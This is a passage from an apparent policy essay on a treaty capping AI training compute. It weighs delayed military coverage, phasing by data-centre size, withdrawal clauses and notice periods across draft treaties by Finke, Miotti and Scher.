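Governments could cap companies' AI training at once and commit to bringing armed forces under the cap on a fixed date, perhaps two years later. Ministries could sign without immediately stopping any work, and engineers would have time to improve the monitoring devices that secret sites need. The cap would protect against misuse from the first day, because companies could no longer train larger models for the public.

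Earlier two-stage agreements have had mixed results. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to little more than research on the ozone layer, but binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The parties to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty declared their aim of ending all nuclear tests, but governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996, and it has never taken effect. Finke borrows the two-stage design of the ozone treaties but would impose the limits from the start, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion.

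Miotti's draft treaty commits countries to negotiate in good faith to prevent an AI arms race, but governments can negotiate for decades without result. A stronger clause would extend the cap to military programmes automatically unless every party agreed to a delay, so a government that wanted more time would have to persuade all the others.

With two military runs a year, each with a 1 percent risk, two years of waiting carry a 3.9 percent chance of catastrophe, while ten years of a permanent exemption carry 18 percent. But if companies move other runs into defence contracts and raise the number to eight a year, the chance over the two years is 14.9 percent, not far below the 18.2 percent without any cap. Companies would have a strong reason to do this, so the treaty would need to forbid new defence contracts for large runs from the beginning.

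This compromise is most likely to fail around the date itself. By then the armed forces would depend on models that nobody else may build, and a government could leave the treaty shortly before the extension.

Drafters could instead phase in the treaty by the size of the site. Scher and colleagues do this for locating and monitoring chips. Their schedule covers sites with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth and more than 100 by the hundredth, whoever owns them. A cap that followed the same order would reach the largest military sites first.

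### A right to leave instead of an exemption

Governments that fear falling behind could accept a cap without exemptions if they had a right to withdraw. Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, the formula that several arms control treaties use. His example is a country outside the agreement that had been far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the cap before that country could overtake them.

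Finke bases the notice period on how long construction takes. He assumes that a training run at the limit needs roughly as much computing power as one American data centre contributes to a frontier run today. The fastest schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in around four, so he recommends four months' notice. That is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements, where it falls at the 28th percentile. A lower cap would call for even shorter notice, because an outsider could build a smaller site sooner. The notice period could be longer if members could reliably predict or prevent other countries' chip purchases.

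Scher and colleagues address the opposite danger, that the country leaving will itself build superintelligence. Their draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other states may still use force against it after it leaves. An army could hardly treat withdrawal as a substitute for an exemption, because it would lose the chips it needs for training. Miotti's treaty falls between the two, requiring six months' notice but not the surrender of chips.

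Under Finke's version, armed forces give up large training runs only while the treaty holds, a condition many governments have accepted for other weapons. During that time, the cap protects fully against loss of control, and no one can steal or misuse large military models because none exist. Both benefits could disappear quickly. A country with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP about a month after its notice expired, and its rivals would probably have used the four months to prepare their own runs.

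The clause's main weakness is that it lets each government judge what counts as extraordinary. Finke rates such clauses high for preserving sovereignty but low for accuracy, meaning that a country's exit is little evidence of whether AI has become safe. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty under a similar clause in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise its withdrawal.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party generally can't leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A government might still try to justify leaving by arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally, and Finke thinks a likely example would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He also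 suggests limiting the agreement to five years at first, after which the parties would agree on conditions for relaxing it, extend it by two years or let it end. A defence ministry might accept a five-year commitment more readily than a permanent one, but it could spend the fifth year preparing for a large training run on the day the limit expired.
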